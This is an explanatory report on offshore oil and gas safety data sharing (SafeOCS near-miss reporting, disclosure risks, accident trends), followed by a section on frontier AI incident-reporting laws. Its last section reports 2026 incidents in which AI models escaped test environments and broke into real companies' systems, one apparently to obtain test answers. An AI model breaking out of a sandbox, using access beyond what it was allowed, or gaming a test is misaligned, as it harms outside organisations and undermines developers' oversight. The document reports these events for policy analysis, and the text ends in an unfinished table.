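BTS could not calculate reliable failure rates because nobody has a complete list of which valves are in which wells. It estimated from BSEE records that companies had installed at least 850 nitrogen valves, but manufacturers' sales figures suggested about 1,500. The 43 failures over eight years amount to roughly five per 100 valves on the first estimate, or three on the second. Engineers disagree about whether flat or curved flappers, the hinged plates that close the well, leak more, and BTS could not settle the question. Most of the leaks in nitrogen valves involved flat flappers, which is unsurprising because most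 of these valves have flat flappers.

Operators could not give a root cause for about a third of the failures, usually because the valve was still in the well. Removing it requires a rig, which can cost more than the well's remaining oil is worth. Operators try cheaper remedies first, such as soaking the valve in solvent or opening and closing it repeatedly. This is sensible for a single well, but manufacturers rarely get to examine a failed valve as a result.

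BTS has offered to prepare data for manufacturers that want to study their own models, but confidentiality limits this too. For instance, to compare valves with different pressure-equalizing features, BTS would need serial numbers from the manufacturer and the operators' permission to share their failure data.

Manufacturers have since improved the seals, but the new design doesn't fix valves already installed thousands of feet down a well. Hundreds of similar nitrogen valves are still in use in the Gulf.

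## How many companies take part, and why did near-miss publication stall?

By May 2022, 22 companies had agreed to send near misses and other safety events to the Industry Safety Data (ISD) program, the voluntary part of SafeOCS. The operators among them produced about 90% of the oil and gas from the Gulf's federal waters. Yet in January 2026 the public charts of these events still dated from April 2023. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS), which runs SafeOCS, had paused them because readers might be able to identify the companies that supplied the data.

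### What the participation figures measure

SafeOCS began taking voluntary reports from workers and companies in May 2015 but received few. Eighteen months later, BSEE official Doug Morris called the response "lukewarm", according to Gentile (2016) in S&P Global. A couple of larger companies had promised to take part, but only verbally.

Nine companies joined the pilot that the Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS) began planning in January 2018: six operators, two drilling contractors and one service company. BTS counted about a hundred companies as eligible, so fewer than one in ten took part.

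In July 2018 the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement announced that participation had risen from 3% to 59%, but its director, Scott Angelle, did not say 59% of what. The figure doesn't match the 2017 data on mandatory failure reporting, though a reader could easily have taken it for a measure of compliance because the announcement accompanied a report on blowout preventer failures, which operators must report by law. Safety+Health reported that 18 of 25 active operators (72%) had filed equipment failures for 2017, and that they accounted for 45 of 59 rigs (76%).

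The 59% is almost certainly a share of oil and gas production. Offshore Engineer (2019) reported that operators in the voluntary program accounted for 3% of OCS production in 2016 and 85% in 2018. That account also starts at 3%, so 59% was probably an intermediate figure. It is very unlikely to be a share of companies, because that would have meant about 59 participants, and the pilot had nine. Two information sessions in July and December 2018 doubled the number of participating companies, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' report on the pilot, *Industry Safety Data Program for the Oil and Gas Industry* (2019).

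BSEE's later versions of the claim are inconsistent. In a foreword to the pilot report, Angelle wrote that participation had grown from 4% of oil production to more than 80%, and called this a 2,000% increase. WorkBoat's *Recent initiatives have increased safety offshore, BSEE director says* gave the same two shares but an increase of 2,733%, which matches a rise from 3% to 85%. Both percentages are large mainly because the starting share was so small.

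The best later figures, from the National Academies, show that 22 companies had made commitments by May 2022. They included 16 operators, which accounted for about 92% of Gulf production in 2020 and 87% in 2021. Both percentages cover the same 16 operators, so the drop does not reflect departures. About 39 operators were producing oil or gas on the OCS at the end of 2021. If all 16 were among them, about two-fifths had joined, and the other 23 shared the remaining 13% of production.

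| Date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3% or 4% | Participating operators' share of production |
| 2018 | 9 of about 100 | Companies in the pilot, out of those eligible |
| July 2018 | 59% | Not stated; probably share of production |
| End of 2018 | 85% | Participating operators' share of production |
| May 2022 | 22 | Companies that had agreed to take part |
| May 2022 | 92% or 87% | Share of 2020 or 2021 production held by the 16 operators among them |
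| April 2026 | 60 | Respondents assumed in a paperwork estimate |

The last row comes from BTS's notice proposing to renew the program. Federal agencies have to estimate how much work a data collection will cause, and BTS assumed 60 respondents for that estimate. The figure is not evidence that membership has nearly tripled since 2022.

A company that has agreed to take part may not have sent any data yet. The National Academies said in one passage that the 22 companies had made "commitments", but in the conclusions that companies accounting for 92% of production were already providing data. Neither passage shows how many companies had uploaded a file.

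Production is also an odd measure of near-miss coverage. A drilling contractor produces no oil of its own, so it adds nothing to the 92%, although contractors work most of the hours offshore. Only six of the 22 companies were not operators. The Center for Offshore Safety reports its members' share of hours worked, which would be more informative here too.

### What the pilot found

The nine companies in the pilot sent slightly more than 130,000 records for 2014 to 2017. After BTS removed duplicates and events outside the Gulf, 9,668 events apparently remained. BTS then excluded 656 that happened on land and 381 that were unrelated to work, such as back pain from gardening at home that continued offshore. That left 8,631 events, or about one for every 15 records received.

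Just over half of the events (4,448) concerned personal safety, and 1,072 concerned process safety. About a quarter had environmental consequences. An event could belong to more than one group, but fewer than 1% involved both personal and process safety.

Only about a dozen of the process safety events were in Tier 1, the most serious class. About 80 involved well control, and in more than a third of those nothing was damaged, spilled or delayed. BSEE's incident table shows eight losses of well control for the entire OCS from fiscal 2014 through the end of 2017. The pilot's nine companies supplied about ten times as many well control events, but their count included kicks that crews had handled successfully and equipment that needed attention, which a near-miss program is meant to collect for study.

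The published analysis made little use of them. BTS explained that crews had shut in the well to deal with kicks and that rigs had lost working time as a result. It did not report how long crews had taken to notice the kicks, which was the important question about the Deepwater Horizon's kick of March 2010.

Some of the more mundane findings were easier to act on. Clothes dryers caused many of the fires in living quarters, because they malfunctioned, towels smoldered after being taken out, or workers left forbidden cigarette lighters in their pockets. In engine rooms, insulation tended to catch fire on hot exhaust pipes. Many falls resulted from defects in the metal grating of platform walkways. BSEE had apparently noticed the grating problem independently. WorkBoat reported that the agency inspected 42 facilities for bad grating and open holes in July 2019, before BTS published the pilot's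 results.

The data also had large gaps:

- In 42.5% of leaks with environmental consequences, BTS knew neither what had leaked nor whether the crew had contained it. In another 26.2%, it knew that a liquid had leaked but not whether any had reached the sea.
- A quarter of all events lacked a usable cause, and companies used different methods to assign one.
- For more than 500 events, BTS could not classify what the crew had been doing.
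- BTS received few safety observations, the notes that workers make about one another's safe and unsafe habits, because several companies kept them in separate databases.

BTS could not turn the counts into rates either, because it had no matching figures for how much work the companies had done. The National Academies found that the program still lacked these figures several years later.

Two of the nine companies had supplied a large portion of the events. BTS considered this a possible source of bias, since the results might reflect how those two companies worked and kept records. It expected the problem to shrink as more companies joined. Such an imbalance also makes it harder to publish data without revealing which companies supplied it.

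### Why BTS paused the dashboard

In February 2022 BTS opened a public online dashboard of interactive charts that initially covered events from 2018 to 2020. Readers could click the bars to filter the data by type of event, area of safety and quarter of the year.

The dashboard's last update is dated 6 April 2023. In a notice, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics attributes the pause in updates to "data disclosure limitations" and says it is trying to bring in new participants, which would make it harder to identify the companies that supply the data. The notice was still posted in January 2026.

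A total can reveal who supplied the data even when it contains no names. Suppose three companies report 100 gas leaks between them:

| Company | Leaks |
|---|---|
| A | 60 |
| B | 30 |
| C | 10 |

BTS publishes only the total, 100 leaks. B subtracts its own 30 and learns that A and C had 70 together. If B also knows that C is small, it can guess that A had nearly 70. A actually had 60, so the guess would be about 17% too high, which is close enough to embarrass A.

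Statistical agencies have a standard test for this, called the p-percent rule. They remove the two largest contributions from the total and compare what remains with the largest one. If the remainder is less than p% of the largest contribution, the total is unsafe to publish. The agency chooses p, and a higher value gives more protection. With p set at 20:

Remainder: 100 − 60 − 30 = 10

Minimum: 20% × 60 = 12

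The remainder is too small, so the agency would withhold the total. The rule focuses on the two largest companies because the second largest can best estimate the largest one's figure. In a voluntary program, participants are therefore better placed than outsiders to identify one another.

Now suppose ten companies report the same total of 100 leaks, with contributions of 15, 13, 12, 11, 10, 10, 9, 8, 7 and 5. When the second-largest company subtracts its own 13, it is left with 87 leaks spread over nine competitors, so it learns very little about any of them. Subtracting the two largest contributions from the total leaves a remainder of 72, and the minimum is 3, so the total is safe.

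Ten companies are not always enough, though. If one had 60 leaks, another had 32 and the other eight had one each, the remainder would be 8, and the total would fail as it did with three companies.

It would be wrong to assume that BTS uses this rule, because the only numerical safeguard on the dashboard page is an asterisk in place of any count below five. The asterisk protects rare events but would not protect company A, since 100 is far above five.

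Filters add to the difficulty because every bar on every chart is a separate total. The companies' combined figures for a year might be safe to publish when those for a single quarter are not, because one operator had most of that quarter's fires. Hiding a small number may not help if readers can work it out from the others. If a year's total is 40 and the first three quarters show 12, 14 and 11, the hidden fourth-quarter figure must be 3. BTS would have to hide a second quarter as well.

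Readers can also use other public records to try to identify participants. The pilot report mentioned a worker who died in an explosion while a tank was being cleaned in a confined space. BSEE recorded an average of one death a year on the OCS from 2014 to 2018, and its spreadsheets list the operator and facility for each incident. A reader might therefore find the accident and conclude that the operator or one of its contractors had taken part in the pilot. That participation may not have been public.

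The pause suggests that fewer than 22 companies contributed substantially to the published data. If 22 companies had been sending similar numbers of events, BTS should have been able to publish at least broad totals. Either far fewer were sending data or a few dominated, as they had in the pilot, but BTS has not said which.

Even small new members would help if they reported the right kinds of events. In the example with three companies, two newcomers with one leak each would raise the remainder to 12, just enough to pass. But a company that runs a few old platforms and drills no wells can't help disguise another company's kicks. To disguise those, BTS needs more companies that drill, but operators with about nine-tenths of production had already agreed to join by 2022. BSEE promoted the program by its share of production, but a few large operators can provide most of that share and still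 be too few to conceal which of them reported an event.

BTS could publish less detail in the meantime, for example by combining several years or dropping the quarterly filter. It could also ask the largest contributors to accept the risk, since the law allows disclosure with consent. Crews would probably learn more from one good account of a kick than from a bar chart of 80 kicks, so another option is to issue short written lessons without counts, as the Center for Offshore Safety does.

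### The 2026 renewal

The Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS) needs approval from the White House budget office to keep collecting the reports. The budget office first approved the program in August 2018. According to the BTS clearance record, that approval appears to have expired in November 2021, and the budget office reinstated it in March 2023. The dashboard was last updated about a month later, so the lapse does not explain the pause.

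In April 2026 the Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS) announced that it would seek another renewal. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* notice invited public comments for 60 days, which comes before the budget office's decision. No decision seems to have been made public by early October. Approval would let BTS keep receiving near-miss reports, but it would not make the results any safer to publish.

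BTS is also interested in using language models to analyze the data. They might help sort written accounts from companies that use different terms for the same job, which took BTS's staff and outside experts considerable effort in the pilot. But faster sorting would not restart the dashboard, because too few companies take part to keep their data anonymous.

### Why companies join or stay out

Legal protection is the reason companies and BTS mention most. In 2018 BTS told the budget office that companies were very reluctant to share detailed data without it. The nine companies in the pilot said that the law and their agreements with BTS had settled their concerns. In *SafeOCS Industry Safety Data (ISD) Program*, a presentation for prospective members, Collia and Pittman (2018) stressed this protection and promised that BSEE would not see the published results before anyone else.

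But the same protection was available in 2015, when few companies joined, so it can't have been enough by itself. Morris said in 2016 that the industry still needed confidence that the protection would hold. BSEE hoped companies would gain that confidence by sending their required equipment reports through SafeOCS. By 2018, companies could also send their own databases without reformatting them. *Safeocs*, a 2023 conference abstract, describes this option and the legal protection as the program's two distinguishing features.

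Angelle credited BSEE's leaders, who had urged executives to take part. He may well be right, given how quickly participation rose, but he was describing his own work, and several things had changed at once. It is also hard for a company to refuse an invitation from the agency that inspects its rigs. Some operators may have joined to please BSEE without intending to send much data, which would help explain how a program with commitments from 22 companies could have too little to publish.

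Taking part also takes staff time. During the pilot, the companies' staff attended 16 group meetings over nearly two years. Later members have less to do, but some keep records of injuries, leaks and investigations in separate systems and must combine them for each submission. The conference abstract lists cybersecurity among the problems that BTS had to address. A single database of an industry's mistakes would be an attractive target for hackers, and a law against disclosure would not prevent a breach.

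The Society of Petroleum Engineers also blamed company culture. In its report on the 2016 summit with BSEE, which Gentile quoted, it called for "a better safety culture" and more willingness to share information within each company. If workers expect to be blamed for reporting a mistake, their employer has little to send to BTS, regardless of any legal protections.

The largest companies are most at risk of re-identification because their figures are the easiest to estimate from a total, yet BTS needs their data most. Smaller operators are safer but may see little reason to join, since anything BTS publishes is free even to companies that contribute nothing. While its dashboard is out of date, BTS also has less to show companies deciding whether to join.

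## Has sharing made offshore work safer?

Injuries serious enough to keep someone from normal work were about half as common per hour worked on the Outer Continental Shelf in 2025 as in 2010. The record shows no such clear improvement in fires or losses of well control. No blowout like the Deepwater Horizon's has occurred since 2010, as *Ten Years Into the Gulf Research Program* in Issues in Science and Technology noted, but blowouts on that scale were rare before 2010 too. It is hard to tell how much of any improvement came from sharing data, because equipment, rules, the amount of work and reporting practices all changed in the same years.

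### Injuries and deaths

The table groups BSEE's yearly figures into longer periods because one bad accident can dominate a year's figures. Hours and injuries from 2020 on are BSEE's corrected figures. Deaths, fires and losses of well control for 2025 come from BSEE's incident table.

| | 2010–14 | 2015–19 | 2020–22 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per year (millions) | 117 | 79 | 61 | 71 |
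| Occupational deaths, total | 20 | 10 | 14 | 3 |
| DART injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.81 (with COVID) | 0.29 |
| Losses of well control, total | 22 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| Losses of well control per million drilling hours | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Fires per year | 121 | 81 | 109 | 165 |
| Oil spills of about a barrel or more per year | 22 | 17 | 11 | 11 (2023–24) |

DART cases, which keep someone from normal work, are the best guide to injuries because confusion over BSEE's form before 2018 affected the form's other line for injuries. The DART rate fell from 0.45 in 2010 to 0.27 in 2015, stayed near 0.3 through 2024 apart from the COVID years, and dropped to 0.22 in 2025. The rate for all recordable injuries fell further, from 1.25 to 0.47, but the confusion over the form makes its early figures less reliable.

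SafeOCS can't have caused the early improvement, because it received its first reports in 2015. The Center for Offshore Safety is a more likely cause, but it only began collecting Safety Shares in 2013, when the DART rate had already fallen to 0.33.

Excluding the eleven Macondo deaths, offshore deaths show no clear trend. There were nine in 2010–14 and 24 in 2015–22, over almost the same total hours worked. Helicopter and lifeboat accidents killed eight of the 24, and COVID killed three. Chance could easily explain the difference between the remaining 13 and the earlier nine. The three deaths since 2022 all come from BSEE's higher count for 2024.

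### Losses of well control, fires and spills

Losses of well control became rarer after 2013, then more frequent. BSEE calculated a rate of more than 0.2 losses per million drilling hours for each year from 2021 to 2023, compared with a previous high of 0.13. Those three years had about an eighth of the drilling hours worked between 2010 and 2024 but almost a third of the losses. Chance alone would seldom produce such a cluster in three years chosen beforehand, but it would do so more often in the worst three of fifteen years, picked out afterwards.

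The count also gives equal weight to very different events. Three of the four losses in 2021 were underground, meaning fluid flowed from the well into exposed rock, but each counted the same as an escape at the surface.

The incident table lists no losses of well control for 2024 or 2025, but the 2025 figure looks wrong. BSEE's *Accident Investigation Report* (2025) describes a loss of well control on 21 April 2025, when oil and gas escaped from an old Apache well that a crew was plugging. About 20 barrels of fluid came out, and all 22 people left the platform. Apache phoned BSEE that evening but did not send the written report due within 15 days, which may be why the table omits the event. Apache reported no injuries, so the escape would not have affected the injury rate either.

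Fires are harder to interpret. BSEE counted 130 in 2010 and 160 in 2024, while the number of platforms and active rigs fell by 58%. Fires per platform or rig therefore roughly tripled, from 0.037 to 0.109, but fires per hour worked rose by only about two-thirds.

Much of the increase may come from BSEE's 2019 guidance on soot and charring. Without the 64% of fires that had no visible flame, the 2024 rate is about 0.039, close to the 2010 rate for all fires. The adjustment is rough because nobody knows how many flameless fires operators reported in 2010. Fires in the most serious class fell from about eleven in 2022 (9% of fires) to about three in 2024 (2%), which is encouraging but covers only three years.

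Gas releases rose even more sharply, from 20 in 2019 to 121 in both 2024 and 2025. Bud's Offshore Energy raised the possibility that aging platforms or the work of dismantling them might be responsible. More thorough reporting might also explain the increase.

The number of oil spills of a barrel or more fell from 22 in 2010 to six in 2024. The volume spilled is a much less useful guide, because one spill in 2017 released 16,152 barrels, about three-quarters of all the oil from spills above 50 barrels between 2011 and 2024.

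### What the National Academies concluded

The National Academies committee that reviewed offshore safety in 2023 had much the same data, ending two years earlier. It hoped to describe how the risk of a catastrophe had changed over time, but concluded that it could not estimate this from the data, because the process safety figures were volatile and the newer indicators covered too few years.

The committee instead relied on its members' judgment, informed by their experience, briefings and published research. It divided the management of major risks into 15 elements in five areas: safety culture, people's training and authority, how well equipment and procedures suit the people using them, hardware, and regulation. It rated the "maturity" of each element on a five-level scale, both at the time of Macondo and at present. At level 5, an organization keeps reducing its risks. Because expectations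 rise, a company that stops improving may later get a lower rating.

According to the National Academies' *Summary of Chapter Conclusions* (2023), the industry was generally between level 2 ("concerning") and level 3 ("neutral") in the first four areas, and at about level 3 in regulation. Individual companies ranged from level 1 to level 4. The committee found considerable improvement since Macondo, and the National Academies credited several changes together:

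- compulsory safety management systems (SEMS);
- stricter requirements for well control and production safety equipment;
- better collection and sharing of near misses and other indicators;
- companies' responses to what the data showed;
- better training in well control;
- inspections that BSEE targeted by risk.

This is informed support for sharing but weak evidence that it prevented accidents. The maturity scale measures how well companies and the regulator manage hazards, and the committee treated better data sharing as an improvement in management. More sharing could therefore raise the industry's rating before anyone knew whether there were fewer blowouts.

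### How long would it take to see a difference?

Losses of well control are too rare for better reporting to have solved the committee's problem quickly. Suppose they average four a year, a reform cuts the true average by 30%, to 2.8, and an analyst compares *n* years before the reform with *n* years after it.

1. The expected totals are 4*n* before and 2.8*n* after, a difference of 1.2*n*.
2. For independent rare events, the variance of a total equals its expected value. The variance of the difference is therefore 4*n* + 2.8*n* = 6.8*n*, and its standard deviation, the usual size of the chance variation, is √(6.8*n*).
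3. Analysts commonly accept a 5% risk of seeing a change when there is none, and want an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting a real one. To achieve both, the expected difference must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard deviations.
4. Setting 1.2*n* = 2.8 × √(6.8*n*) gives *n* = 2.8² × 6.8 ÷ 1.2² ≈ 37.

The analyst needs about 37 years of data on each side of the reform. If the reform were the 2013 agreement to build SafeOCS, the data would have to run from the mid-1970s to about 2050. At BSEE's actual average of 2.9 losses a year for 2010 to 2024, the analyst would need about 50 years on each side. The calculation also assumes that companies do the same amount of work every year and report it in the same way, and neither is true offshore.

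A larger effect would show up sooner. If the reform halved the average from four to two, 12 years of data on each side of the reform would be enough. Changes in more frequent events can be detected even faster. With 200 injuries a year, an analyst could detect a 30% fall in about nine months. This is one reason injury rates are popular with managers, who want to know whether last year's program worked.

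Counting near misses might get around the problem. The SafeOCS pilot collected about 80 well control events over four years, or 20 a year, from only nine companies. At that rate, detecting the same 30% fall would take a little over seven years of data on each side of the comparison. But a fall in near misses would be evidence of a lower blowout risk only if the two rise and fall together.

### Do small accidents predict large ones?

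The safety triangle is an idea that goes back to the work of Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance specialist, in the 1930s. It has a few serious accidents at the top, many minor ones below them and a much larger number of near misses at the base. If the proportions stay roughly constant, a company that has fewer near misses should also have fewer disasters.

Drilling in US waters has not followed this pattern. The recordable injury rate in drilling and well work fell from 1.53 in 2010 to 0.59 in 2023, while the rate of losses of well control rose from 0.06 to 0.21. In its highlights for 2022, BSEE (2023) reported drilling injuries near or below their historic lows and losses of well control still near the previous year's high level. A manager who judged the risk of a blowout by the injury rate would have drawn the wrong conclusion. But there were only a handful of losses of well control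 each year, too few to show that the two rates are unrelated.

The National Academies also cited research on construction, which found that the total injury rate did not reliably indicate the risk of deaths or predict major accidents. Offshore, too, a long quiet period did not mean that the danger had gone. Several disasters occurred from the late 1970s through the 1980s, including the sinking of the Ocean Ranger off Newfoundland, which killed 84 people, and the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, which killed 167. About 20 years then passed before the Montara blowout off Australia in 2009 and Macondo in 2010.

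The physical causes are different too. Better handrails prevent falls but do nothing for cement.

The triangle is more plausible when small and large events share a cause. The Deepwater Horizon's crew was slow to notice a kick in March 2010 and missed a far worse one in April. The National Academies accepted that process safety incidents should be better warnings than injuries, but cautioned that these incidents are not directly related to the probability of a disaster. A well has several barriers, and the failure of one is weak evidence of whether the others would hold.

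A high count can even be a good sign. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS) found that operators with more blowout preventer pulls while the equipment was out of operation tended to have fewer during operation, when a failure is more dangerous. Companies can also learn a great deal from finding out why a single near miss happened, even if the yearly total is a poor forecast.

### Everything changed at once

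Even a clear fall in accidents would not show that sharing had caused it. The SEMS rules took effect during the first few years after Macondo, and the Well Control Rule followed in 2016. That rule both tightened equipment requirements and made failure reports compulsory, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects.

The number of platforms in the Gulf also fell, from 3,389 in 2010 to 1,413 in 2024, according to BSEE. Companies have decommissioned more than 1,800 older shallow-water wells since 2010, which the National Academies considered a reduction in overall risk. That reduction would have happened without data sharing. But the average age of platforms rose from 24 years at the start of 2010 to almost 37 in 2022, which may have increased risk.

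The amount and type of work also varied. Total hours rose to 127 million in 2014, fell to about 51 million in 2020 and recovered to 69 million in 2025. The number of active rigs fell from 124 in 2010 to 49 in 2024. Well maintenance without a rig took place in 28 blocks of seabed in 2010, 707 in 2016 and 171 in 2024. Dividing by hours corrects for changes in the amount of work but not for a shift from drilling new wells to repairing old ones.

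Comparing companies would be more informative than comparing years. Participation in the voluntary part of SafeOCS grew rapidly between 2016 and 2018, so an analyst could check whether operators that joined improved more than those that stayed out. Outsiders can't do this properly because they don't have a full list of who joined and when, but BTS could, since it has the list and BSEE's incident records. But the companies that joined were probably already different from those that didn't. There would also be too few blowouts to compare, so BTS would have to use leaks, equipment failures or injuries.

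Published near misses have also had little time to affect safety. The National Academies blamed part of the delay on companies' fear that sharing would expose them to legal liability, despite the protections available. Participating companies may have learned more from their own dealings with BTS, but drillers at other companies had only the pilot report and a public dashboard that BTS updated for 14 months.

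### Cases where reports changed something

Tracing what one report led to is easier than finding its effect in national figures. In the clearest case, a manufacturer redesigned a telescopic joint seal after operators reported failures. But operators must notify manufacturers directly, so this kind of improvement doesn't depend on SafeOCS or on hiding the operator's name.

The National Academies thought that analyses of why equipment failed could lead to changes across the industry. They noted that only ten of the 389 failures initially counted for 2021 came with a full root cause analysis. The committee credited companies with "proactive responses" to the data but gave no example in its summary.

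Shared reports have influenced written guidance more visibly. The Center for Offshore Safety wrote its guide to operating procedures after members' reports repeatedly identified procedures as a problem, and IOGP based its Life-Saving Rules on years of accident reports. Both changed what companies tell their workers to do, but that doesn't show whether crews then had fewer accidents.

BSEE can act more directly on the reports it receives under its own rules. Falls, slips and trips accounted for 22% of injuries between May 2024 and April 2025, according to Bud's Offshore Energy. BSEE inspected 19 facilities run by 17 operators to understand the problem, found common weaknesses in training and in identifying hazards, and published recommendations in a safety alert. However, this was a personal safety problem, and there were enough injuries to make a pattern obvious.

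The Apache escape in April 2025 had a simpler cause than a lack of sharing between companies, because Apache's written procedure left out known problems with the well. Work reports from 2019 and 2021 showed that the part of the wellhead that failed had leaked before, and that an earlier crew had set a plug because gas was reaching the surface. The procedure also included a step to remove a valve that was no longer in the well. The crew saw seawater leaking from the wellhead before the job went wrong but did not stop to discuss it.

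BSEE blamed poor communication between successive crews and said that a complete well history and better planning would probably have prevented the release. Apache already had that history, so another company's report would not have helped. Other operators with old wells can learn from the release because BSEE's district office investigated it and published an account that names the company, the well and the missing information. Such accounts have become less common. District offices completed 31 investigations in 2024, a third fewer than the average for the previous four years, according to Bud's Offshore Energy.

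## How do frontier AI developers report and share incidents now?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, must report some incidents to governments, but mostly after a death, an injury or major damage. The main laws do not require them to warn one another, but they have voluntarily agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses. They also sometimes publish accounts of what went wrong.

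In 2026 four developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during tests run by the same outside firm. The earliest known case went unnoticed for about seven months.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The deadline is 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* The report can be short, but it must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to the statute's text as reproduced by Counsel Stack.

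These reports are exempt from California's public-records law, but the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The attorney general can also seek penalties against the company, whereas SafeOCS was designed to keep reports away from officials with that power.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office may accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative reporting standard, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of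 frontier AI models*. This could spare developers some duplicate reports if the federal government adopts such a standard.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives them one way to show that they comply. It sets the deadline for a first report by the type of harm. A developer has two days after learning of a serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

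| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
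| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests; other government bodies may see reports | Unclear for individual reports; the office will publish annual reports on AI safety | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Near misses | Only some cases of deception by a model | Only some cases of deception by a model | Not reportable on their own |

The European dates come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has also said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This may slightly reassure a developer's lawyers, but it does not stop the Commission from using the report to start an investigation.

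### Do the laws cover near misses?

An encyclopedia entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, lists four kinds of critical safety incident under New York's law:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
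- a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls, outside an evaluation, in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

California's list is nearly the same, because New York revised its bill to match several of California's definitions. California's *SB 53* defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

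Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm. If a model left its test environment and entered a stranger's computer without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer, the developer would normally not have to report it.

The European rules are broader in one respect, because a developer must report a disruption that its model is "reasonably suspected" of causing, according to ALLAI (2025). The AI Office can therefore learn of an incident before anyone has proved the cause, but only if there has been a disruption. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* pointed out that the code left the criteria for reporting open, so it is hard to predict which events count as serious.

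Developers may still have to keep records of near misses. According to act legal, the Commission expects them to track possible warning signs continuously, because such information is easily lost before anyone realizes it matters. In California, large developers must also send the state a quarterly assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. A developer could mention a near miss in one of these assessments but does not have to describe past events.

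### What developers tell one another

The main private channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that the industry supports. Meserole (2026), its executive director, listed its six members in testimony in June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes three categories:

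- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that could compromise a model, such as ways around its safeguards.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* calls the exchange between companies voluntary, and the agreement does not seem to oblige members to report any particular incident. In its later *Progress Update*, the Forum said members had shared information of all these kinds, including collections of known ways around safeguards, and that this had helped them improve security. Because the exchanges are private, outsiders cannot check whether one company supplied most of the information or whether any company held back something important.

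A faulty test environment at an outside supplier does not fit neatly into these categories. It is neither an attack on a model nor a flaw in one. If a model used the fault to break into a real company, that would show a capability of concern, but by then the most useful warning for other developers would be about the supplier.

The Forum treats incident reporting as a separate activity. Its slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting and Incident Response*, describe these reports as typically one-way, from a company to an authority after an event. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has since called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing. It also wants developers to be able to brief government agencies informally on early findings, which could include near misses.

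The White House accord of 29 September 2026 adds little to incident sharing between AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, which is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these measures requires a company to tell another about an incident. An auditor might find an incident the company had missed, but would presumably report it to the company's board.

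Developers also publish incident reports on their own websites, and each decides what to include and when to publish. Databases can collect these reports but cannot fill in what a company has left out or not yet found. For example, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, an entry dated 1 September 2026, placed Anthropic's incidents between April and July. Eight days later, Anthropic disclosed one from January.

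### The 2026 intrusions

The disclosures began with a separate incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, according to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). It made the attack public on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July. It later revealed that the agents had also compromised accounts at four companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Another bot from a top AI company escapes and hacks multiple firms* (2026).

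OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that models had entered the systems of three organizations. It identified the outside tester as Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models for several developers. The models had been working on simulated break-ins and had been told they had no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet.

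In one test, the fictional company the model was supposed to attack had the same name as a real one. OpenAI, Meta and Google models also attacked real systems during tests run by Irregular.

| Developer | When it happened | When the developer found out | When those affected found out | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
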